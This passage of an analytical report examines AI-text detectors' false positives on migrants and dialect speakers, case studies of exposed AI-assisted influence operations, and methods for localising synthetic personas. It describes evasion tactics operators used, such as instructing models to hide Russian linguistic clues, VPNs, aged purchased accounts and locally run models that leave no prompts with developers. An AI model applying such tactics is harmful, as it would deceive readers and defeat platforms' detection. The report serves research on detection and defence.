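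The last row shows why the order of an investigation matters. If other evidence has already narrowed the search to a group in which 30% of accounts are fake, the ordinary detector from the second row becomes useful. A second test can also narrow the search. Of the 585 accounts flagged in the first example, another test with the same error rates would flag 81 fake accounts and about 25 real ones, raising the share of fakes from 15% to 77%. Human reports can serve as the second test, and in the social network experiment they slightly improved the software's precision.

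This calculation assumes that the second test wrongly flags different people from the first, but cultural cues often wrongly flag the same people. A woman who moved to Leeds from Vilnius last year may have an unusual name for her age and city, write idioms that no local would use, get the bus routes wrong and have a new account. A moderator might count these as four independent signs that she is invented, though her recent move explains all four.

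### Real people mistaken for generated ones

False positives cannot fall evenly on all writers, as Garland shows by applying the total variation (TV) limit to one group of writers at a time. If a text detector catches a share t of generated texts, its false-positive rate for a group must be at least t minus the TV between that group's writing and the model's. For example, if the detector catches 90% of generated texts and a group's TV is 0.6, it must wrongly flag at least 30% of that group's texts.

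An average can hide this. If a tenth of the 9,900 real accounts belong to such a group, a false-positive rate of 30% produces 297 errors among its 990 members. With an overall rate of 5%, that leaves 198 errors among the other 8,910 people, a rate of 2.2%. Garland intends the theory as a way to interpret observed errors, since nobody has directly measured these distances for individual writers. The theory also covers only detectors that judge a single text, so a platform can avoid the bound by collecting other evidence.

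People writing in a second language are the best-studied group. Garland cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors together classed 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as generated. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service. For the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as human-written, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100% depending on the detector. Four detectors that rely on simple word probabilities flagged nearly all of these manuscripts, while Binoculars, which compares the probabilities assigned by two language models, flagged almost none.

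A low false-positive rate doesn't by itself make a good detector, because a program that never flagged anything would also score 0%, and the manuscripts included no generated texts to catch. The results are still a reason for caution about combining tools, since the two text detectors inside TRACE-Bot, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, wrongly flagged 25% and 99.9% of the manuscripts at their standard settings. TRACE-Bot uses their scores as evidence rather than as final decisions, which should limit the effect of such errors. Social media posts also differ from academic papers, so these error rates may not carry over.

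Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with the version a native speaker had edited. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered the rate for another detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. A migrant who asks a friend to correct her English could therefore become more likely to be flagged on one platform and less likely on another, even though no AI wrote any of her text.

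Dialect may cause similar errors. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) ran four detectors on human-written tweets. On three of them, recall was lower for African American English than for standard American English (0.20 versus 0.35, 0.71 versus 0.97, and 0.52 versus 0.72). If recall here means the share of human tweets that the detector recognised as human, the second detector wrongly flagged 29% of the African American English tweets and 3% of the standard ones. For Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, it would have flagged 65%. However, the paper doesn't define recall clearly. It claims to evaluate only human texts. If so, every text labelled human would be labelled correctly and precision would be 100%, but the reported values are much lower. The direction of the difference is plausible, but the exact rates are not reliable.

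The evidence about autistic writers points to a smaller effect. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums with similar personal stories. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%, and after adjustment for other differences, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums.

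The cause is unclear. Detectors of this kind tend to flag predictable text, but the posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable. The detector was built for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Posting in an autism forum is only a rough sign that someone is autistic, and some of the posts from after 2020 may have been AI-generated. The study is reasonable evidence of a difference in one old tool, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is in current ones.

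Checks on names can penalise migrants even without a text detector. The Spanish register used in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* includes only names that at least 20 residents have. A person from a small immigrant community may have a name that is common in her country of birth but absent from the Spanish list. Software that treats unlisted names as invented would group hers with names like Zorvath and Zephyrine.

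Garland recommends that institutions measure a detector's false positives separately for each group before relying on it, and that they never use a score as the only evidence against anyone. Both are harder for a platform than for a university, which knows who its students are and can ask them to explain their work. To measure how often it wrongly flags migrants, a platform first has to find out which of its users are migrants, and it cannot trust what suspected accounts say about themselves.

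## What exposed fake accounts in real influence operations

Before language models, foreign grammar and misused idioms were common signs that an online persona was false. In 2016, a hacker calling himself Guccifer 2.0 told the news site Motherboard that he was Romanian, but answered clumsily when its reporter switched to Romanian. His answers raised doubts but didn't show who was writing. A 2018 US indictment attributed the persona to Russian military intelligence officers and alleged that they had used a Moscow server to look up English phrases, including "worldwide known", a few hours before the phrases appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post.

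Language models have made non-native phrasing a much weaker clue. Scammers have used ChatGPT to write messages that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes as potentially "less obviously non-native than traditional scams". Some early users of these models accidentally posted OpenAI system messages in their campaigns, The Decoder reported in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI named a network "Nine—emdash line", partly after China's claimed boundary in the South China Sea and partly after the em-dashes in the network's posts. Such traces suggest that a program wrote a post, but they don't contradict the persona's claimed background.

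### Outrage at the Grinch

In late 2024, the network analysis company Graphika found more than 500 Telegram accounts that posed as ordinary people with pro-Russian opinions. Some claimed to be US citizens on the southern border, and others claimed to be Arab immigrants to the United States. Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) reports that the names, dialects and profile pictures looked plausible at first glance, and that the operators probably used language models to write comments in several languages.

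On 12 December 2024, a Telegram channel about migration from Latin America shared a video of a drug raid in Lima. The Peruvian police had filmed it as a seasonal stunt, in which an officer dressed as the Grinch broke into a drug den with a sledgehammer. Within minutes, the network's accounts posted 28 AI-generated replies that missed the joke. They treated the costume as a sign that the US government had its priorities wrong, and some mentioned Ukraine. The network also left 45 comments about the Israel–Hamas war and US immigration under an advertisement for a skincare product. In Moldova, another research group, OpenMinds, found accounts from the network blaming President Maia Sandu for bad weather.

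The personas replied to a post about a police officer in a Grinch costume with comments about foreign policy, a social mistake that readers can notice without knowing anything about Lima. But real people also rant about politics in odd places online, such as under an advertisement for face cream, so the stronger sign is that a single video drew 28 such replies within minutes. Graphika blames prompts that specified topics without accounting for the post being answered, so an instruction to skip irrelevant posts might have prevented much of this.

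Users noticed the fake accounts without being asked to look for them, unlike the participants in most of the experiments described earlier. They called the accounts bots, and administrators deleted posts or banned accounts. One member of a Russian-language group said they were fed up with the bots and asked where the admin was. Graphika doesn't report how many generated comments users accepted as genuine or how often they accused real people of being bots. The network was still active a year after its discovery.

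Better evidence came from the operators' carelessness, and it didn't depend on how well an account imitated an American or a Moldovan. Some profiles contained the prompt for generating replies, which strongly suggests that a language model was writing the replies. Accounts also used the same profile pictures, changed their profiles at the same time and used similar phrasing, which linked them to one another.

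### The "Svetofor coalition"

The clearest cultural mistakes in a recent operation come from the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. An article on its website called Germany's coalition of socialists, liberals and greens "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and would hardly occur to a German or English speaker. The same operators were connected with American Observer, a Telegram channel that posed as a US outlet. Its profile promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

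A current chatbot would be unlikely to make either mistake, and ChatGPT probably made neither. OpenAI's models did not write the website's articles. A Slavic speaker seems to have drafted some of them and then machine-translated them. One operator used ChatGPT to make the channel's profile picture, but OpenAI doesn't say that ChatGPT wrote the profile text. When the operators had ChatGPT write social media comments, they told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. The mistakes therefore remained in text that they had apparently not asked it to correct.

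The institute also had problems that required no cultural knowledge to detect. OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The website presented Kate Howell as a migration expert, using an Australian food chemistry professor's photograph. Kate Hooper was a real co-author of the article beside the photograph.

None of these errors started the investigation. OpenAI was looking into social media posts generated by a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote their prompts in Russian, and the posts led it to the institute. As far as the company knows, nobody had publicly exposed the campaign before. Yet the Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers, so if those counts were genuine, many people could have seen the line about "hazzy".

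The Slavic phrase would also have been weak evidence by itself, because Israel has a large Russian-speaking population and a genuine Israeli institute might well publish a bad translation from Russian. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences. The Russian prompts, together with instructions to hide that the writers were Russian, are much harder to explain innocently.

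OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which removed 24 accounts and pages. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the institute's personas posing as analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees, with generated photographs and videos. The operators paid for advertisements partly in Guatemalan quetzals, an odd choice for an Israeli institute whose main audience was in France, though Meta doesn't say that the currency helped expose the operation.

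### Seven invented journalists

An Iranian operation that OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines" used personas that fooled editors as well as readers. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) names its seven invented journalists, including Jenny Williams, Michael Harrison, Noah Lamington and Ervin B. Hoskins. Most claimed to be American, and names like Jenny Williams suit that claim. Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand, where people might have found his name funny because a lamington is a well-known sponge cake there.

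The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles in roughly a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. One of Hoskins's columns, about the cost of the US war with Iran, appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful and appropriate for his readers. He did not check who Hoskins was because it came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception, and tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

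The operators gave ChatGPT English drafts and asked it to assess them against an outlet's submission guidelines. They could accept its revisions and then have it write the email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote Harrison's professional biography. An editor who searched for one of these names might find earlier articles, a biography and several social media profiles that seemed to confirm one another.

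An opinion column also requires much less local knowledge than Anya would need as a Leeds pensioner. Hoskins could write about American foreign policy without mentioning his street, his parents or how he got to work. Editors expect a polished, somewhat impersonal style, which language models produce easily. Nothing in the reported details suggests that a cultural mistake made anyone suspicious.

The platforms' information contradicted the biography. X showed that Hoskins's account had connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram gave its location as Iran. An American journalist working in Tehran could have shown the same locations, but Hoskins's profile did not mention living abroad. OpenAI also had the prompts, most of them in Persian, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used VPNs, which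 hide a user's location, and had ChatGPT draft internal reports on their work.

Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the bylines, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The operation still kept placing articles until October. An editor who had never heard of Meta's investigation would have had no reason to reject a competent column.

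In 2024, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said of operations that mixed generated and human writing that AI helped operators write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). Bogus Bylines partly solved that problem by placing articles in outlets that already had audiences. Its social media comments received few likes or replies, but one of the outlets that ran its articles had nearly two million Facebook followers.

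A freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard also got past editors at Business Insider and Wired, which removed articles under that byline in 2025 after failing at first to notice that they were probably AI-generated. Сизов (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, compares this case with that of Hoskins and notes that it was unclear who or what was behind Blanchard. In the Hoskins case, by contrast, OpenAI's checking tool identified his photograph as made with OpenAI software, and the company judged that a commercial firm was probably running the operation for a client.

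The clearest mismatch between a persona and its author may therefore be visible only to the AI company. Jenny Williams writes like an American columnist, but the person directing her writes in Persian. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes the same mismatch in an earlier operation, in which users wrote prompts in Persian and accounts posing as residents of the target countries posted the results in English and Spanish. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes invented Chinese immigrants and US-based personas that encouraged an influencer to criticise the United States. Their operators asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. A prompt in Persian is not proof by itself, since an Iranian-American might write one too, but the evidence is stronger when the user also asks for help with reports on running fake accounts.

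### Real people with a false employer

The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in the same month as Bogus Bylines had less need to imitate local people because it employed them. The Social Research Center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. According to Antoniuk, Russian operatives seem to have controlled it through an invented identity. They recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did their research in good faith without knowing that they were working for Russians.

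These employees wrote much of what the center published. Tests of their Spanish, local knowledge or friendships would have found nothing wrong, because they were real people describing places they knew. The deception was about who employed them, so in Donath's theory their fluency was an honest signal, even though it helped a deceptive organisation.

The operation was mainly meant to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of its work seemed intended to affect politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators used ChatGPT to write forged documents, which they passed off as leaks, and scripts for recordings. Some of the claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to deny them. OpenAI's investigation, rather than these denials, connected the center with ChatGPT users who wrote in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. OpenAI called the operation the most complex attempt to run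 a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

Other operators have obtained local knowledge in similar ways. Meta removed a network of pages that was run from France and Spain and aimed at France and seven African countries. Meta linked the network to foreign freelancers, who were probably working for Russians, and noted that the pages had local branding and "regional nuance". About 184,200 accounts followed at least one of the pages. Another network, which originated in Iran, posed as news outlets in Azerbaijan. The people behind it were Azerbaijanis, who presumably had little trouble with the language. Its Instagram accounts had about 77,200 followers.

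Professionals may also use a model to produce more of what they already know how to write. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, mentions a former editor-in-chief of the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, who used the chatbot Claude to churn out articles. Someone with that background would be well placed to correct a model's mistakes about Moldova.

Operators can also copy the details of a real person's life. In a case that Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed in September 2026, an operator gave the model about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. The operator used the output in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted impostor. Mina doesn't report how convincing they found it. The posts would have given the model the activist's habits and opinions,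 so it had much less to invent than for a fictional person. An acquaintance could still have asked about something the posts didn't mention.

### Accounts run by AI agents

In September 2026, The New York Times reported on influence networks run mostly by AI agents. *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, says that state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and used them to post false information about politics and current events. US officials described this as one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

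US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the networks to their operators. The Jerusalem Post doesn't explain how, and it mentions no cultural mistakes by the accounts. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users. This is a plausible judgement about the technology in general, but not a measurement of these accounts.

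One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The Times reported that the company ran roughly 1,000 fake accounts to manipulate discussion of the coming Israeli election, using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company was doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. He said it had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked and their comments did little to increase engagement. Posting on both sides of an argument is consistent with a technical test, but also with an attempt to inflame the argument. Cultural details in the profiles could not settle the dispute over what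 the accounts were for.

Buying accounts also helps an operator because the accounts may already have the age and history that detection software looks for. In a separate fraud investigation, Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes their makers were probably storing them so they would look older when used.

Every influence network in Meta's report used some form of generative AI that the company could identify. One persona, aimed at Armenians in Germany, was "Ani, 25", who divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and promised honest opinions about Armenia "without the bullshit". Ani is a common Armenian name, and the profile used the German spelling of Yerevan. Another Iranian network invented activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta, used only American and Canadian internet addresses, and gained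 about 79,400 Instagram followers. Meta found it through an internal investigation and mentions no mistake about either city.

### Which evidence settled the cases

The table separates a persona's cultural mistakes from other kinds of evidence. A dash means the reports discussed above mention no evidence of that kind for that case.

| Operation | Cultural slip | Coordination | Technical trace | AI company's records |
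| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OrdinAIry People | Outrage at a joke; a president blamed for the weather | Same pictures, simultaneous profile changes, many replies within minutes | Prompts in profiles | – |
| International Burke Institute | "Svetofor coalition"; unidiomatic English in a "US" profile | Accounts that posted mainly the institute's articles | – | Russian prompts; requests to hide Russian clues |
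| Bogus Bylines | – | A byline already known from an earlier campaign | Location data on X and Instagram; generated photograph | Persian prompts, pitches to editors, internal reports |
| Social Research Center | – | – | – | Russian prompts; fake leaks and audio scripts |
| IntelEye's accounts | – | Comments to raise engagement | Method of tracing not stated | – |
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | – | – | Links to Iran, not described | – |

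The two operations with cultural slips also left the most careless traces of other kinds. An operator who doesn't read comments before posting them may overlook both a missed joke and a stray prompt. A cultural slip can therefore be a good reason to look more closely at an account, even when it wouldn't justify removing it.

The kinds of evidence also differ in what they show. A stray prompt shows that somebody used a language model, which many honest people do. Shared pictures and simultaneous changes connect accounts but may not identify their owner. Location data suggest where the owner is, unless the owner uses a VPN. The AI company's records come closest to showing intent, because operators tell the model what they want. But outsiders usually see only the examples that the company chooses to publish, so they must rely on its judgement about the rest.

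### Operations that nobody has found

These cases are a poor sample of influence operations because they include only the ones that somebody detected. Suppose that 100 operations are running and half of them make noticeable cultural mistakes. If investigators find 60% of those and 20% of the rest, they will know of 40 operations, 30 of which made mistakes. Three quarters of the known cases would then contain mistakes, compared with half of all operations.

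Four of the six cases in the table contain no reported slip, despite this bias. Current models and operators may make few obvious slips, or investigators may see them and not publish them. Meta removes networks for deceptive behaviour, not for what they post, so it has little reason to record that a supposed student in Atlanta got the name of a neighbourhood wrong. A company might also keep quiet about a slip so that operators don't learn to avoid it. Six cases with such different reporting cannot show how common slips are.

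The method of detection also determines which operations become known. Meta argues that behavioural detection remains effective against AI because behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis identified the networks it removed. This reasoning is partly circular, since a network that successfully hid those signals would not be in the report. Some networks came close to hiding them. An Iranian network aimed at several African countries, whose personas included nurses and women's rights advocates, used clean devices and disguised its internet addresses to leave few links between accounts. Meta learned of the Burke Institute through OpenAI.

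AI companies can find operations that have left few traces on social media. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* argues that these companies should report regularly because they can see activity that platforms and governments may miss. They can catch a persona, however convincing, if its operator is a customer. An operator who runs a downloaded model on private computers leaves no prompts with the model's developer. If more groups do what the Times described, the company records that settled several of the best-documented cases will cover a shrinking share of operations.

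Leaks don't depend on how a persona behaves, so they can reveal a company's methods even if no one has identified any of its fake accounts. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, suggest that it was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. But leaks are rare, and a company's internal documents may exaggerate what its product can do.

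Hired locals are probably under-represented among exposed operations for another reason. The Social Research Center's staff were unlikely to show the usual signs of foreign authorship, and they knew too little about the operation to reveal it. OpenAI found it because its managers used ChatGPT for other tasks. A similar organisation that paid honest researchers and wrote its forgeries without ChatGPT might have escaped detection by both the AI company and readers looking for cultural mistakes.

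An operation can also stay hidden because it is ineffective. DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quality and quantity of foreign influence campaigns, but says questions remain about whether these campaigns change public opinion. Many of the accounts described here had few readers, so few people could have noticed their mistakes.

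## What better localisation repairs and what it leaves

Some of the exposed operators got their local knowledge by hiring local people. Researchers and companies have also tried to give language models this knowledge directly, usually for ordinary purposes such as training a chatbot in Japanese or testing mental-health software in Bengali. Their published methods differ in what they give the model.

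| Method | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label in the prompt | A nationality or language | Answers in that character |
| Demographic skeleton | Census, labour and name statistics | A population of profiles, with descriptions that a model writes |
| Posts or values surveys | A real user's posts, or a set of survey values | A life story or profile |
| Further training | Local text or example answers | A changed model |

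### A label in the prompt

The easiest way to localise a persona is to change a few words. Xu and Abdullah tested this in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026). They took 12 English personas of people with depression, which earlier researchers had validated clinically, and added only a nationality and a language, leaving the rest of each description in English. This gave them 12 personas each for the United States, China, Bangladesh and India.

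GPT-4o-mini, playing a therapist, interviewed every persona five times. A language-model judge then read the interviews of two personas, without seeing their descriptions, and chose the more depressed one. The personas' scores on a standard depression questionnaire determined the correct answer. Twelve personas make 66 pairs in each language. The table shows how often each judge was right, excluding ties.

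| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Every judge did best in English. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language does not reliably preserve the signs of illness, but they accept that weak judges could produce the same pattern. For Bengali, weak judges are probably the main cause of the drop. GPT-4o-mini ranked 61 of the 66 Bengali pairs correctly, only two fewer than in English, so the interviews must have contained most of the signs that the Llama model missed. GPT-4o-mini did worst in Mandarin, where it lost only six pairs. Models have far more Mandarin text to learn from than Bengali.

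The study had no clinicians or native speakers as judges, so it can't show whether a reader in Dhaka would have found the Bangladeshi patients believable. An interview could preserve the order of severity and still describe depression in a way that nobody in Dhaka would.

Telling a model to answer as a native speaker of a language is also a poor substitute for having it answer in that language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), Won and Hu gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, 600 questions about work, friends, family and relationships from an English-language forum. In one condition, the model read and answered a translated question in one of 12 other languages, and the researchers had the answer translated back into English. In the other, it answered the original question in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

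One person asked about a boyfriend who answered every complaint with "I didn't mean to". Writing in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship, not as an attack. When it played a Korean speaker writing in English, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. Across all the questions, the personas writing in English used more words for friendliness and belonging, but an automated judge rated their advice less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings.

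Won and Hu also had the models choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and trying a less direct approach. The models chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases for the original English questions, 32.3% when given foreign personas and 28.8% when working in the other languages. The personas therefore moved the models only about a third of the way from their English rate to their rate in the other languages. Won and Hu did not ask any Koreans or Swedes what they would advise, so we can't tell whether the foreign-language answers are more accurate.

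### Explaining the difference to the model

A longer prompt can bring generated text closer to human writing. In a second experiment in Wang and colleagues' study of nine languages, the annotators who had become good at recognising generated text wrote new prompts describing the differences they had noticed. The same models then wrote the texts again. For six of the datasets, the annotators judged that the new texts had fully or partly closed the gap with human writing in just over half of the cases.

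The Kazakh encyclopedia articles and the Arabic tweets improved most. The new Kazakh articles had more names and dates and fewer repeated sentence patterns, but culturally specific details remained difficult. The new tweets described everyday feelings more convincingly, though irrelevant hashtags and misplaced optimism often made them identifiable as AI-generated. Chinese student essays still followed the sequence "firstly, then, moreover, finally".

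Two measurements support the annotators' impression of their own prompts. The annotators became less accurate at picking out the human text, and 19 of 26 detection programs did worse on the new texts. But the experiment is a weak test of cultural repair. The new prompts, as the paper summarises them, asked for specific details, a less rigid structure, and more variety in length and mood. Telling a model to be less vague about Kazakhstan gives it no new facts about the country. The finding that cultural nuance remained difficult therefore applies to instructions about style, and a prompt containing local information might do better.

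### Skeletons from official statistics

Official statistics are one source of such information. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes national sets of personas whose basic facts come from a statistical model. *Measure what Matters* (2025), a study that needed invented American police officers, describes how a model of this kind works. It first draws a postcode, with its city and state. It draws names using statistics on sex and ethnic background in that postcode, and education using the postcode's own statistics. The occupation then depends on education and age. Leaving out the draws for age, sex and ethnicity, the probability of a particular person is roughly

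P(place) × P(name | place, sex, ethnicity) × P(education | place) × P(job | education, age)

The vertical bar means "given". Anything missing after the bar has no direct effect, so in this formula a person's sex doesn't influence their job.

A language model then turns the skeleton into a description. For the Singapore set, NVIDIA (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The first release, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), drew on US census data and academic research on names and personality. *Nemotron-Personas-Brazil* contains six million personas based on official census and labour data, and *Nemotron-Personas-India-Extended* also matches statistics on religion and spoken languages. By September 2026, according to *NeMo Data Designer*, there were ten regional sets in 15 languages or scripts, for regions home to about 2.4 billion people.

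NVIDIA advertises *Nemotron-Personas-USA* as having "cultural grounding", by which it means alignment with regional and demographic statistics. This is a narrow definition of culture. A census can be used to put the right number of retired cooks in Leeds, but it doesn't record how they complain about the buses. The language model fills in that detail, so its usual patterns still appear in the personas.

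The skeleton repairs a good deal. In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Joonhyung Bae (2026) checked the South Korean set of one million adults against official figures and reports that the shares of men and women were correct to within 0.1 percentage points, while the shares of the provinces were off by 0.06 points on average. The names avoided the repetition found in generated stories and also suited people's ages. Old-fashioned names such as Sunja made up 14% of names among people born before 1950 and 0.25% among those born from 1990 to 2007. A Leeds population made in this way would contain very few 61-year-olds called Anya.

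Filling in the skeleton also makes individual personas steadier. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a DeepSeek model expand skeletons from an old US income dataset. They shortened five of the profiles and gave each full and shortened version the same personality test 300 times. They then grouped the results without using the personas' identities. The groups matched the five personas moderately well for the shortened profiles (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and almost perfectly for the full ones (0.98).

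Detail can therefore improve an individual persona while making the simulated population worse, as it did in the election simulation by Li and colleagues. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem in their standard profiles, which had a positive bias that they tried to reduce with further prompts.

### Correct totals, wrong combinations

Even when each fact about a persona is drawn from the right statistics, the facts may not belong together. For example, a group of 400 women might be half aged 65 and half aged 25, half living in a seaside town and half in a university city, and half called Susan and half Chloe. In the real population, most of the older women are called Susan and live in the seaside town. The simulation loses this pattern because it draws age, place and name separately.

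| | Real, seaside | Real, city | Simulated, seaside | Simulated, city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Susan, 65 | 144 | 36 | 50 | 50 |
| Susan, 25 | 4 | 16 | 50 | 50 |
| Chloe, 65 | 16 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| Chloe, 25 | 36 | 144 | 50 | 50 |

The simulated and real populations each have 200 women of each age, 200 in each place and 200 with each name, so anyone who checked only these totals would find nothing wrong. But the simulation has 100 young Susans, compared with 20 in the real population.

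NVIDIA avoided this mistake in Korea by matching names to birth years. But its documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation independently. Bae found the largest errors in combinations that involve work or military service.

| Combination | NVIDIA's Korean personas | Official or survey figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29% | 10% |
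| Women among managers | 40% | 19% |
| Women among clerical workers | 41% | 53% |
| Professionals among education graduates | 40% | 83% |
| Men on active military service | 1.1% (ages 19–25) | 26–29% (ages 19–22) |

The age bands in the last row differ, but that can't explain the gap. Even if no man aged 23 to 25 served, the real share for ages 19 to 25 would still be about 15%. In the dataset, men in their early thirties are more likely to be serving than men in their early twenties, which people in a country with conscription would find odd.

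Bae measures the link between sex and occupation with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link). V was 0.21 for the personas and 0.36 for real workers, so the dataset kept about 58% of the link, below the 70% minimum Bae had set. The result depends partly on how one sorts 2,120 job descriptions into official categories. When Bae reviewed 757 of them by hand, the share rose to between 71% and 73%, just above the minimum. The bias towards equal numbers of men and women remained under both methods.

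Another caveat is that the education row compares personas of graduates of all ages with figures from a 2018 survey of recent university graduates, although restricting the personas to ages 23 to 26 widened the gap. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) adds that Bae tested combinations which NVIDIA had openly described as independent, and compared each with official figures for only one date and one definition of the population. NVIDIA doesn't identify the exact tables it used, so outsiders can't tell whether some of the smaller differences come from using a different year.

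The size of the problem varies by country. About half of the construction labourers in the American set are women, compared with roughly 4% in the census survey. In the French set, none of the six occupational groups fell outside the range Bae allowed. The official categories are broader in some countries than in others, so these results can't be used to rank the datasets by quality.

Any one profile of a female machine operator in Ulsan is believable. The error becomes visible only when someone counts the women among the operators, who would be about three in ten instead of one. The skeleton has removed mistakes that a reader could notice in a single profile, but left those that can be found only by checking many profiles against the right official table.

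More tables would fix some of these errors, and NVIDIA's software allows one fact to depend on another. But the number of combinations grows quickly as facts are added. Ten age bands, two sexes, seven levels of education, nine classes of occupation and Korea's roughly 250 districts make 315,000 combinations, so a million personas would average about three per combination. Statistical offices seldom publish tables that detailed, partly because people can be identified from a cell that contains only three of them.

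### Real posts and values surveys

A real person's writing already contains combinations of details that occur in life. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) collected public posts from users of the social network Bluesky who had posted between 100 and 1,000 times over two years. They removed identifying information and had Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, write a first-person life story from each user's posts. Other models then answered survey questions while playing about 3,000 of these people. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier collection of life stories that a larger model had invented without posts.

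| | Invented stories | Stories from posts | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from real answers, 2018 survey | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Distance from real answers, 2021 survey | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Error in links between answers, 2018 survey | 2.46 | 2.30 | 0.42 |
| Error in links between answers, 2021 survey | 2.14 | 2.12 | 0.33 |
| Stories that contradict themselves | 63% | 18% | 4% |

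The last human figure is for short personas that people had written. Lower numbers are better in every row.

The clearest gain is in consistency, though some contradictions remained, such as a man born into a wealthy family who wanted to help his immigrant parents with their living expenses. An automated judge counted the contradictions and agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time, so the consistency figures are approximate. Opinions improved much less. The distance from real answers fell by about 12% on one survey and hardly at all on the other, and it remained roughly five times the human figure. The links between answers, which show how opinions combine, barely improved on the 2021 survey.

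The posts also supported only part of each story. Rahimzadeh and colleagues split the stories into single claims and found that the posts supported 75% of them when the model had more than 200 posts to work from, but only 58% when it had fewer than 20. The model made up the rest or got it wrong. Much of a persona based on someone who rarely posts is therefore invented or wrong, and the method excludes people who don't use Bluesky or don't write in English.

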